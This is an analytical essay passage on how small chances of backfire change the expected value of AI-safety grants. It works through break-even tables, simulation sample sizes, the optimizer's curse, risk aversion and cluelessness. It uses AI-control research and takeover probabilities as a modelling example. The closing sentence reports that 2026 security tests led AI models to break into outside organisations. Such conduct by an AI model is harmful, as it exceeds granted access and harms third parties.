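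A veto rule also blocks more good grants as a fund adds reviewers. If five managers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly seeing a severe danger in a good grant, and any one of them can block it, the fund rejects 41% of its good grants. Requiring two objections reduces that to 8%, but it also lets a dangerous grant through when only one manager recognizes the danger. Asking for written reasons helps here too, because a lone objector with a specific, checkable reason can convince a second manager.

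## Testing how much a small backfire probability changes the result

Most inputs for backfire are judgements or placeholders, so a modeller needs to know how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. In a simple model, the modeller can work this out with arithmetic. A simulation needs further tests, because its result can have the wrong sign even when every input is right.

### Where the sign and the ranking change

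The table gives the average effect of a project, assuming it has any effect, as a multiple of the benefit size b. The last column gives the harm at which the average is zero, calculated with the break-even formula.

| Chance of a good effect (s) | h = 0.3b | h = b | h = 3b | h = 10b | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.96 | +0.89 | 99b |
| 95% | +0.94 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.45 | 19b |
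| 90% | +0.87 | +0.80 | +0.60 | −0.10 | 9b |
| 80% | +0.74 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.20 | 4b |
| 70% | +0.61 | +0.40 | −0.20 | −2.30 | 2.3b |
| 60% | +0.48 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.40 | 1.5b |

If a project that has an effect has a 10% chance of backfiring, its expected value becomes negative only when the harm is more than nine times the benefit. Harm that large would be implausible for most research papers, but it is more plausible for a campaign that might turn a political party against regulation, or a grant that might help found another AI company.

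Small errors in s matter most near the break-even point, where the average effect is close to zero. Lowering s by one percentage point always lowers the average effect by 0.01 × (b + h). When harm and benefit are equal, this drop is 2.5% of the average effect at s = 90% and 20% at s = 55%.

A funder who is choosing between projects may need to change the decision well before the sign changes. Suppose a one-sided model that counts every effect as a success gives an AI project a score of 100 and a malaria charity a score of 85. A 10% chance of equally large harm lowers the AI project's score to 80, and the malaria charity wins. If the alternative is worth a fraction c of the one-sided estimate, the AI project stays ahead only when

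s > (c + h/b)/(1 + h/b)

When c is zero, this is the ordinary break-even formula. When c is 0.85 and harm equals benefit, s must be above 92.5%.

The two thresholds are almost the same when the one-sided estimate is far above the alternative. A commenter on Hazem's career calculator suggested using the CCM's default backfire inputs for AI. If the calculator's original risk reduction describes what happens when research helps, these inputs lower the career's value from $5.1 million a year in donations to $3.1 million. Hazem's check, which replaces the default probability of catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38%, lowers it to about $2.5 million. In both cases, someone who could otherwise donate $50,000 a year would still choose research. Donating would be better only if s were less than one percentage point above break-even, or below it.

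These percentages all assume that the project has an effect. If a modeller instead estimates the chance of backfire directly, for example as a one in a thousand chance that a grant makes things worse, they have to compare it with the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Break-even harm if the chance of backfire is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500b |
| 5% | 50b |
| 0.5% | 5b |
| 0.05% | 0.5b |

A 0.1% chance of backfire is negligible for a project that will probably work, but if the chance of success is only 0.05%, backfire is twice as likely as success. A harm half as large as the benefit then cancels the expected gain. Projects meant to prevent extinction often belong near the bottom of the table. People also find it hard to tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.1% chance, so a modeller who guesses the two probabilities separately could easily get the sign of the result wrong. It is usually safer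 to estimate q and s instead.

### How many draws the mean needs

Suppose the CCM's megaproject, if it succeeds, lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10,000, for example by removing 1% of a 1% risk. With the default chances of success and backfire, each draw has a 1.89 in a million chance (a) of showing an extinction that the project prevents, which counts as +V. It has a 0.24 in a million chance (b′) of showing one that the project causes, which counts as −V. In every other draw the project makes no difference. With N draws,

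mean = (a − b′)V

standard error ≈ V√((a + b′)/N)

The standard error measures how far a simulated mean typically falls from the true one. A common rule is to trust the sign of a mean only when the mean is at least two standard errors from zero. That happens when

N ≈ 4(a + b′)/(a − b′)²

which is about 3.1 million draws here. The CCM made 150,000, which would contain 0.3 decisive draws on average, meaning draws in which the project prevents or causes an extinction. About 73% of runs would show no net effect, 24% would show a benefit and 3% would show a net harm. A run with one prevented extinction and no caused ones would give a mean four times too high.

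Even 3.1 million draws would contain only about seven decisive ones, enough to determine the sign of the mean but not its size. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the mean would take 78 million draws.

Larger harms make the problem worse, because they shrink the mean and add to the noise:

| Harm relative to benefit | Draws needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 million |
| 0.3 | 3.1 million |
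| 1 | 9.3 million |
| 2 | 193 million |

So a simulation is least reliable when help and harm nearly balance, which is also when a funder most wants to know the sign.

The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration. An effect ten times as large would need a tenth as many draws. The CCM also counts catastrophes short of extinction, so its default run may have included far more draws in which the megaproject made a difference.

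The calculations so far give every extinction the same value, V. The CCM's averages became unstable when users extended the model beyond its default of a thousand years, because V then varied enormously. Rethink Priorities assumes that people eventually settle space at a constant speed in every direction, so the settled volume grows with the cube of time. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the same organisation, compares this cubic growth with slower paths. A civilisation that lasts twice as long produces twice as much value if the value of each year stays constant, but about 16 times as much with cubic growth.

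Variation in V multiplies the required number of draws by the mean of V² divided by the square of the mean of V. If V equals 1 in 99.9% of possible futures and 1 million in the other 0.1%, the multiplier is about 1,000, so the required number of draws rises from 3.1 million to 3.1 billion.

A modeller with a smaller sample might not notice anything wrong. A run of 30 million draws would contain about 64 decisive ones, and in 94% of such runs none of them would involve the enormous future. In those runs the mean would be positive and look stable, with a standard error of about a sixth of its value, but it would be about 1,000 times too low. In most of the remaining runs, one decisive draw would involve the enormous future and determine the result. The mean would be about 20 times too high if the project prevented extinction in that draw, and hugely negative if the project caused it.

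The CCM's averages swung between positive and negative for this reason. A member of the team explained in the comments that the most extreme draw can determine the sign of a run's mean, so if a quarter of effects are harmful, about a quarter of runs may have a negative mean. The swings are not evidence of whether the project is good, since every run uses the same inputs. Rethink Priorities reported that the results settled after billions of draws.

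Another commenter suggested a much cheaper solution, which is to calculate the probability part exactly and simulate only the value of avoiding extinction:

expected value = (1 − q)[s·b − (1 − s)·h] × mean of V

The modeller can then use all 150,000 draws to estimate the mean of V. About 150 of them would involve the enormous future, giving a standard error of about 8%. The simulation can no longer produce the wrong sign, because the bracket determines the sign and V is always positive. The modeller could also simulate only the cases in which the project has an effect and multiply the result by the chance of an effect.

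Rethink Priorities defended simulation as more flexible when it replied to a similar suggestion. Exact formulas work until someone adds a feature they can't handle, and the team thought the CCM's changing levels of risk over time would be hard to model with them. It planned to let users draw billions of samples and to use more direct methods where possible. Michael Dickens, who had worked on the CCM as a contractor, said the team had lacked the capacity to build good numerical methods. He later wrote some in his spare time and found the exact simplifications easy but the general numerical methods much harder. He did not try to run the CCM on them because so much of its code assumes that every distribution is a list of samples. Someone building a new model can avoid most of that work by keeping the chance of an effect separate from its value from the start.

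Drawing shared inputs separately for each project adds another source of noise to comparisons. A user pointed out that the CCM appeared to do this with inputs such as the risk of extinction. Suppose one AI project is 5% better than another, and the modeller estimates the mean of V separately for each, with an 8% standard error. The worse project would rank higher about a third of the time. If both projects use the same draws of V, the error affects them equally and the ranking is correct.

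### When harm is likelier in the largest futures

The formula above multiplies by a single mean of V, which is correct only if backfire is equally likely in small and large futures. Suppose the future is worth 1 with a probability of 90% and 100 with a probability of 10%, so its mean value is 10.9. Harm and benefit are equal in size, and s is 70%. If s doesn't depend on the future, the project scores

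10.9 × (0.70 − 0.30) = +4.36

in units of b, given that it has an effect. Now suppose s is 40% if the future is large and 73.3% if it is small. The overall chance of a good effect is still 70%, but the score becomes

0.9 × 1 × (0.733 − 0.267) + 0.1 × 100 × (0.40 − 0.60) = −1.58

A reader who saw only the overall 70% would have no way of knowing that the project did harm in expectation.

The extinctions that the project prevents would destroy futures worth 6.7 on average, while the ones it causes destroy futures worth 20.8. This has the same effect as making harm 3.1 times as large as benefit, which is above the break-even value of 2.3 for s = 70%. The large future accounts for 92% of the expected value, so the chance of a good effect in that future matters far more than the overall chance. If the overall chance stays at 70%, the project breaks even when s in the large future is 48%.

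Rethink Priorities' CCM draws its inputs independently, apart from a few that it derives from others. The organisation warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where people settle space quickly, the expected value of trying to prevent extinction might be massively negative. It had no particular reason to think this correlation existed, but saw the possibility as a reason to hesitate before accepting the model's results.

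For AI, the chance of harm could be correlated with the size of the future in either direction. Very capable AI could allow rapid expansion into space and also make any capabilities spillover more dangerous, which would make harm more likely in large futures. Alternatively, societies that cooperate well might be better at using safety research and more likely to last a long time. If s is 90% in the large future and the overall figure stays at 70%, the score in the example rises to +8.32. Neither argument is strong enough to justify a particular number, but they show why a modeller shouldn't assume that independence is the cautious choice.

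The CCM's mild default harm gives some protection. If harm is 0.3 times the benefit, the example with s at 40% in the large future scores +2.8 instead of +6.6. The correlation removes more than half of the value but leaves it positive. The project would break even only if s in the large future fell to 18%.

A modeller can test for this without specifying every correlation by estimating how likely the project is to do good in the futures that account for most of the expected value. If that probability differs from the overall s, the simulation should estimate the mean of V separately for good effects and for backfires.

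Varying the size of the future doesn't test how much a small backfire probability changes the result. Muñoz Morán notes that an action could raise the risk, for example by making politics less stable and nuclear war more likely, but models only actions that do no harm. In that model, the value of an action that changes the risk only in the first year is the change in risk multiplied by the expected value of surviving that year. Different growth paths can make this value thousands of times larger or smaller, but they never change its sign.

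### Why the highest estimate is probably too high

Funders usually estimate the value of many projects and choose the ones that score best, which introduces a bias even if every estimate is right on average. A project can score best because it is good or because someone overestimated it, so the estimates for the chosen projects are probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

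In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so picking it overestimates the option's value by that much. This bias shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper claimed. In their correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that when the true values are 1 apart, people who pick the highest estimate choose the best option 73% of the time but overestimate the value of their choice by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 first published.

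The overestimates add up when a model contains many choices. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's account of the problem, describes a decision tree where someone picks the better-looking of two options on each branch. Suppose a fund does this in ten fields where both options are worth zero and the estimation errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate averages 0.56 in each field, so the fund would expect a total of 5.6 from grants that achieve nothing.

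The bias is more serious when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but funding the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the top-ranked charity overall. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the same thing could happen when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers, because the value of the research is much more uncertain.

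The standard correction, from Smith and Winkler, moves each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis, called the prior mean:

corrected estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = 1/(1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

In titotal's simulation, the weight w on a charity's estimate is 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior mean of zero, a speculative charity needs four times the estimate of a grounded one to rank equally. But w depends on how large the spread of errors is relative to the spread of true effects. If AI projects have errors four times as large as those of global health projects, and their true effects also vary four times as much, the same correction applies to both.

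Nobody can observe either spread for AI safety. titotal acknowledges this difficulty and adds that shared errors reduce the bias. A mistake about the value of the future would affect every AI project in a model equally, so it couldn't change which AI project ranked first, but it could rank all of them above the malaria charities. titotal also found no discussion of the optimizer's curse in connection with the CCM, where it seemed especially important.

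### How leaving out harm adds to the bias

Overlooking a harm can only make a project look better than it is, whereas an ordinary error can make it look better or worse. Suppose a fund is considering ten projects, each of which does 10 units of good and 4 of harm. The analysts notice the harm in five of them and miss it in the rest. The first five score 6 and the others score 10, so the fund gives its money to the projects whose harms the analysts missed. Now add a project that does 10 units of good and only 2 of harm, which the analysts notice. It is the best of the eleven, but its score of 8 ranks it below the five projects that scored 10.

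A fund that overlooks harm in every project would avoid this bias unless the most beneficial projects also tend to be the most harmful. Suppose a fund picks the proposal with the highest estimated benefit out of 20. The true benefits average 10 units with a standard deviation of 3, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The chosen proposal's estimated benefit averages 17.9, but its true benefit averages 14. Harm averages 4 units across the proposals and rises by half a unit for each extra unit of true benefit, as it might for research that helps both safety and capabilities. The chosen proposal's harm then averages 6, so its net effect averages 8, less than half the estimated benefit.

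Smith and Winkler's correction wouldn't fix this by itself, because it assumes errors cancel out on average. With w at 0.2 and a prior mean of zero, it reduces a positive estimate by 80% but never makes it negative. If the modeller thinks typical projects of this kind do slight harm and sets the prior mean at −1 instead, an estimate of 10 becomes 1.2, and any estimate below 4 becomes negative. The modeller therefore has to consider backfire when choosing the prior as well as when estimating each project.

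Extra scrutiny of the leading candidates also helps. According to titotal, GiveWell examines its top charities closely instead of explicitly correcting for the curse. It also multiplies the estimated effect of deworming by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment. AI safety projects have no comparable experiments to re-examine, but a fund could ask a second analyst to look only for harms in the highest-scoring projects. The fund should also check the projects just below its threshold, or it might replace a top-scoring project with one whose harms nobody had looked for.

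### What to report beside the mean

Anyone who publishes a mean should give readers enough information to repeat these tests. For the simulated megaproject with a fixed V, that would be:

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean reduction in the probability of extinction | 1.65 in a million |
| Chance that the project lowers the risk | 1.89% |
| Chance that the project raises the risk | 0.81% |
| Harm assumed, relative to benefit | 0.3 |
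| Harm at break-even, relative to benefit | 2.3 |
| Number of draws | 150,000 |
| Expected number of decisive draws | 0.3 |

An estimate of the chance of harm needs to specify which harm it means. The project has a 0.81% chance of raising the probability of extinction, but a 0.24 in a million chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. Someone who compared the first figure for one project with the second figure for another would conclude that the first project was over 30,000 times as dangerous, even if the projects were identical.

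The number of decisive draws is more informative than the total, because most runs of 150,000 draws would contain no decisive ones. A modeller who calculates the probabilities exactly should say so instead of reporting that number, and should also give the standard error of the mean of V. Neither the number of decisive draws nor the standard error accounts for mistakes in the inputs, however many draws the modeller makes.

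If the modeller assumed that s is the same in every future, the report should include that assumption too. If the project was chosen because it scored highest, readers need to know how many others the modeller considered and whether anyone checked them all for possible harm.

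## Deciding what to fund when the sign of the effect is uncertain

In a model, a project may help on average but still have a substantial chance of doing harm. Suppose s is 60% and the harm would be as large as the benefit, b. If the project has an effect, there is a 40% chance that it makes a catastrophe more likely, but the expected effect is still +0.2b. A funder who cares only about expected value should fund this project unless the money would do more good elsewhere. The expected value already includes the chance of harm, so treating that chance as a further reason to refuse would count it twice.

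This answer is less reckless than it sounds. Refusing the grant may spare the funder guilt, but that does not help the people at risk. If the project has a 10% chance of having an effect and b is five in a million, refusing the grant leaves the probability of catastrophe one in ten million higher than funding it would, by the funder's own estimate.

A project that does good on average still has to do more good per dollar than the alternatives. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) describes a model by her Rethink Priorities colleague Laura Duffy that counts only the next 120 to 180 years. Malaria nets are roughly as cost-effective as projects that cut existential risk by less than 1.5 basis points (a basis point is 0.01%) per $1 billion in expectation. In one scenario, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk. If it does, it has a 55% chance of lowering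 the risk and a 45% chance of raising it by half as much. To reach 1.5 basis points in expectation, the project would have to cut the risk by 23 basis points per $1 billion when it succeeds. If it had no chance of backfiring, 14 would be enough. Clatterbuck says researchers typically expect an effective project to achieve between 0.1 and 10 basis points per $1 billion.

### How aversion to risk treats backfire

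Many people aren't willing to judge a grant by its average outcome alone. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* examines what other attitudes imply for donors. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Duffy distinguishes three such attitudes. A funder may want above all to avoid the worst states of the world, may dislike spending money that achieves nothing or does harm, or may distrust bets whose probabilities nobody knows.

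She applied each attitude to two hypothetical types of project for reducing existential risk. The risky type has the larger expected effect but is less likely to have any effect, and more likely to backfire if it does. The scores below are powers of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000 and −3 means a loss of more than 1,000 units. The units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

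| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Making a difference | Avoiding unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Safer, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Safer, effects last 100–1,000 years | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

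If the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and survival, putting extra weight on avoiding catastrophe increases the value of preventing one and the harm of causing one by the same factor. The break-even value of s therefore doesn't change, and none of the projects turns negative. Clatterbuck advises a funder who wants to avoid the worst to pay even more attention to backfire than one who maximises expected value, which makes sense if the probabilities are in doubt but not if they are known. She also points out that the worst outcome may not be extinction. If it is a long and miserable future, such as an AI dictatorship, the funder needs a separate estimate of whether the project makes that future more likely.

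Wanting to make a difference has a much larger effect. One of Duffy's models ranks the changes a project might make from worst to best and gives extra weight to the worst. She describes a funder who would save 10 people for certain unless a gamble on saving 1,000 had at least a 3% chance of success. Expected value would require only 1%. A simple rule that fits this preference raises probabilities to the power 1.31:

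score = b × (chance of helping)^1.31 − h × [1 − (1 − chance of harming)^1.31]

With a 6% chance of helping, a 4% chance of harming and h equal to b, the expected effect is +0.02b. Under the rule, the benefit counts for 0.025b instead of 0.06b and the harm for 0.052b instead of 0.04b, so the score is −0.027b. If the harmful cases had no effect, the score would be +0.025b. The score can fall below zero only when harm is possible, because aversion to achieving nothing can at most shrink it towards zero.

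Duffy's model is harsher still, because it gives a project credit only for catastrophes it actually prevents. In the earlier illustration, the CCM's megaproject had a 1.89 in a million chance of preventing an extinction and a 0.24 in a million chance of causing one. The rule above counts less than 2% of that benefit and weights the harm 31% more heavily. The score would be positive only if the expected harm were below about 1.2% of the expected benefit. This helps explain why Duffy found that a funder with the 3% preference would reject every existential risk project she considered, including the safer ones. The upside-sceptical profile produces a similar result by discounting the best outcomes.

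This attitude is hard to defend when other people's lives are at stake. It can lead a funder to refuse a grant that, by the funder's own estimates, lowers the chance of catastrophe, because the grant might turn out to be a mistake. Clatterbuck once found the attitude plausible but has become less inclined towards it. Her work on these models has instead made her more averse to unknown probabilities.

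That aversion affects risky projects more than safer ones. Suppose the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, b, and a funder thinks s could be 40%, 60% or 80%. The expected effects are −0.2b, +0.2b and +0.6b. With equal weights they average +0.2b, but a cautious funder who weights them 60%, 30% and 10% gets zero, and a more cautious one gets a negative number. If s could instead be 85%, 90% or 95%, all three expected effects are positive, so no set of weights can make the average negative. Similarly, in Duffy's results the risky projects stay positive under mild aversion to unknown probabilities and turn negative under strong aversion, while the safer projects keep most of their value.

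Rethink Priorities has not settled on one of these attitudes. It still plans to calculate expected value, but also to apply other decision theories and look for options that do well under many of them. A project with a low chance of backfire is more likely to pass that test than one with an enormous expected benefit and an uncertain sign.

### If nobody can justify a value of s

Even the cautious funder has to decide which values of s are possible and how much weight to give each. A more radical objection is that nobody can justify those weights. If s could be anywhere from 40% to 80% and harm equals benefit, the expected effect ranges from −0.2b to +0.6b. Unless the evidence favours some part of that range, the funder can't use the model to decide whether to fund the work.

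The average value of s within a range depends on how probability is spread over that range, and no fact about the project makes one spread the neutral choice. If every value of s from 40% to 80% is equally likely, the average is 60% and the effect is +0.2b. If the odds of a good effect are instead equally likely to be anywhere from 2:3 to 4:1, which covers the same range, the average s is 67% and the effect is +0.34b. When the range is 30% to 70%, the choice affects the sign. The effect is zero if probability is spread evenly over s, +0.11b if it is spread evenly over the odds of a good effect, and −0.11b if it is spread evenly over the odds of a bad effect.

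The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this kind of predicament complex cluelessness, in contrast to everyday ignorance about the distant future. Helping someone across the road might, through some unlikely chain of events, lead to an extra dictator next century, but it is equally plausible that not helping would, so the two possibilities cancel out. Arguments about backfire don't cancel out in this way, because the reasons to think a safety technique will prevent accidents are quite different from the reasons to think it will speed up AI, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

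Greaves's main example is malaria nets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and the effects of that change, good or bad, could be larger than the direct benefit. A funder troubled by this kind of uncertainty can't escape it just by moving the money to global health.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, sets out the argument behind his comment on Schmied's list. People have overlooked many of a project's effects and can describe others only vaguely, so he replaces the project's single expected value with a set of values, one for each way of filling in the details that the evidence allows. On his account, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every one of these ways.

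His example is AI control, research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful goals. He assumes the work could change the probability of a lasting AI takeover by anything from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 1 point. In one comparison, the probability falls by 2 points in both cases, but the value of a future under well-meaning humans drops from 2.0 to 0.2, compared with 0.7 for a future under AI. The total effect goes from +0.0058 to −0.0122. In another, takeover becomes half a point more likely instead of half a point less likely, and the total goes from +0.0005 to −0.0045.

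In the first comparison, AI control prevents takeovers as intended, so the doubt is about the value of preventing them, not about backfire. A funder who only wants to prevent a takeover can ignore this doubt.

DiGiovanni says his numbers are deliberately arbitrary, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But ranges this wide make an indeterminate answer almost inevitable, and a funder may not need to narrow them much. When harm equals benefit, ruling out values of s below 50% is enough to justify funding. If the harm is at most 0.3 times the benefit, the expected effect is at least +0.22b across the whole range from 40% to 80%. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can rule out the bad end of the range. Greaves and William MacAskill have written that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni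 thinks this greatly understates the potential for backfire.

### Two replies to cluelessness

The most practical reply is that a funder has to do something with the money, so it has to make a best guess. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that being forced to choose doesn't show that the evidence supports the choice. He is right about that, but a funder who won't name a value of s still acts as if it were above or below break-even. Writing the guess down at least lets other people criticise it. A related reply is that intuition needs to be only slightly better than chance. If the possible harm and benefit are equal in size, an s of 51% gives an expected value of +0.02b. DiGiovanni responds that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about a project's total consequences are even that good.

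Another reply is that the effects of doing nothing are equally uncertain, since a researcher who doesn't get a safety grant may take a job making models more capable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks funders should refuse whenever they are in doubt, but DiGiovanni explicitly gives inaction no special status. Nor is it a reason to fund. Because s already compares the world with the grant to the world without it, uncertainty about what happens without the grant is part of why s is hard to estimate.

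DiGiovanni's argument has a strange consequence for choosing between grants. Suppose a safe grant does 1 unit of good under every plausible set of probabilities, while a risky grant does 3 units of good under some and 3 units of harm under others. A funder who dislikes unknown probabilities would choose the safe grant. Under DiGiovanni's rule, the safe grant is better than doing nothing, but neither grant is better than the other. He accepts such results and thinks other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide people when total consequences can't. Funders who can't accept such results have a reason to keep using best guesses, provided they also report when the plausible range of effects includes both benefit and harm.

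### The value of settling the sign

Research can sometimes reduce this uncertainty. If the probability s that a project helps is 60%, and the possible harm equals the possible benefit b, funding it without knowing the sign yields 0.2b on average. A funder who could learn the sign first and fund only projects that help would average 0.6b. Knowing the sign is therefore worth 0.4b, twice the expected value of funding the project without knowing it.

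Real studies are sometimes wrong. In the table below, accuracy is the chance that a study's result is correct, whether the project is good or harmful. The funder ignores the study if it isn't accurate enough to change the decision.

| Accuracy of the study | Average effect if s = 60% | Average effect if s = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 0.2b | 0.6b |
| 60% | 0.2b | 0.6b |
| 70% | 0.3b | 0.6b |
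| 80% | 0.4b | 0.6b |
| 90% | 0.5b | 0.7b |
| 100% | 0.6b | 0.8b |

A study that is 80% accurate doubles the value of the doubtful project but adds nothing to the more promising one, because a bad result would only lower s from 80% to 50%, which isn't enough to justify refusing to fund it. Research on the sign is most valuable for projects near the break-even point, which are also the ones funders are most likely to argue about.

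These figures, like s itself, are conditional on the project having an effect. If there is a 90% chance that it has none, the perfect study is worth 0.04b instead of 0.4b. Whether the study justifies its cost depends on what else the money could do. If a project's effect is proportional to its budget, a funder with s at 60% could spend up to two thirds of the budget on a perfect study, or half of it on one that is 80% accurate, and still do at least as well as by funding blindly. If waiting for a perfect study loses two thirds of the project's benefit, the funder does no better than by funding blindly.

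The case for research is stronger if one answer applies to many grants. The value of nearly every technical project in a portfolio depends on whether developers respond to better safeguards by taking more risk, so a funder could spread the cost of studying that question over all of them. The case is weaker for a question that affects only one campaign, such as whether it will offend a particular senator.

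Clatterbuck notes that people who dislike unknown probabilities should be willing to pay for research that makes them clearer, and the example shows that a funder who cares only about averages should often pay for it too. DiGiovanni is less hopeful, because a funder might spend a year finding a grant that is clearly better than nothing and still be unable to show that it is better than what they would have done without the research. On his view, the funder then had no reason to do the research. On a best-guess view, the research could still be worthwhile if it removed the worst options.

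### Safeguards and what they cost

A funder can also learn about the sign by starting small. Suppose the first stage of a grant uses a fifth of the money, has a fifth of the effect and reveals whether the project helps or harms. With s at 60%, the first stage is worth 0.04b on average. The funder pays for the rest only if the project helps, which adds 0.48b on average. The total of 0.52b is close to the 0.6b expected if the funder knew the sign in advance. If the first stage reveals harm in only half of the cases where it exists, the total falls to 0.36b, which is still more than the 0.2b expected from funding the whole grant at once.

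Staged funding works badly when harm is sudden or permanent. Nobody can withdraw a published technique from the developers who have read it, and a campaign may not provoke a backlash until it is close to winning. Short grants also make it harder for a project to hire good people, which reduces b.

Limits on publication reduce the harm directly, but usually reduce the benefit as well. With s at 60% and equal harm and benefit, a limit is worthwhile only if the share of the harm it removes is more than 1.5 times the share of the benefit it removes. Restricting a paper to a few safety teams might cut the benefit by 30% and the harm by 60%, which raises the average effect from 0.2b to 0.26b. If the restriction cuts both by half, the average falls to 0.1b. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, so a technique that looked safe to a small group may not be.

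Funders can sometimes pair projects that would backfire in opposite circumstances. Suppose a campaign run with progressive groups gains b if Democrats hold power and loses b if Republicans do, while a campaign with conservative groups loses 0.5b under Democrats and gains 1.5b under Republicans. If Democrats have a 60% chance of holding power, the progressive campaign averages +0.2b and the conservative one +0.3b. Splitting the same budget equally between them yields +0.25b whichever party holds power, assuming effects are proportional to spending. This is 0.05b less than the conservative campaign's average, but the funder no longer needs to know who will win.

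Pairing partly answers the problem of cluelessness, because it can make the result positive even when the funder cannot justify a value for s. The funder still has to estimate how large each effect would be. Both projects also have to be worth funding, since adding a harmful one only to balance the risks would waste the good one's benefit. Campaigns can also undermine each other, particularly if opponents discover that they share a funder.

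The bluntest safeguard is to reject grants with large possible downsides, as some grantmakers try to do when they screen applications. This can sacrifice a lot of expected value, but it makes sense when the decision depends on a probability that nobody can estimate. Suppose a project has a 90% chance (s) of producing a benefit b, and a backfire would usually be as large as the benefit but might be 40 times as large. If 5% of backfires are that extreme, the project's expected value is +0.6b. If 25% are, it is −0.18b. A funder who can't tell 5% from 25% has little basis for approving the grant, despite the 90% chance of a good effect.

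Clatterbuck suggests identifying such grants by asking how much a project would disturb the system it is meant to improve. Giving a hospital protective equipment has fairly predictable effects, but changing how a country governs itself does not, especially when other people will react. She tentatively rates AI governance and evaluations as low-risk, a pause as riskier, and work on new agentic capabilities (the ability of AI systems to act on their own) as riskier still. The security tests that led AI models to break into outside organisations in 2026 suggest that she underestimated the risk of evaluations, at least those that give a capable model the means to attack real systems.
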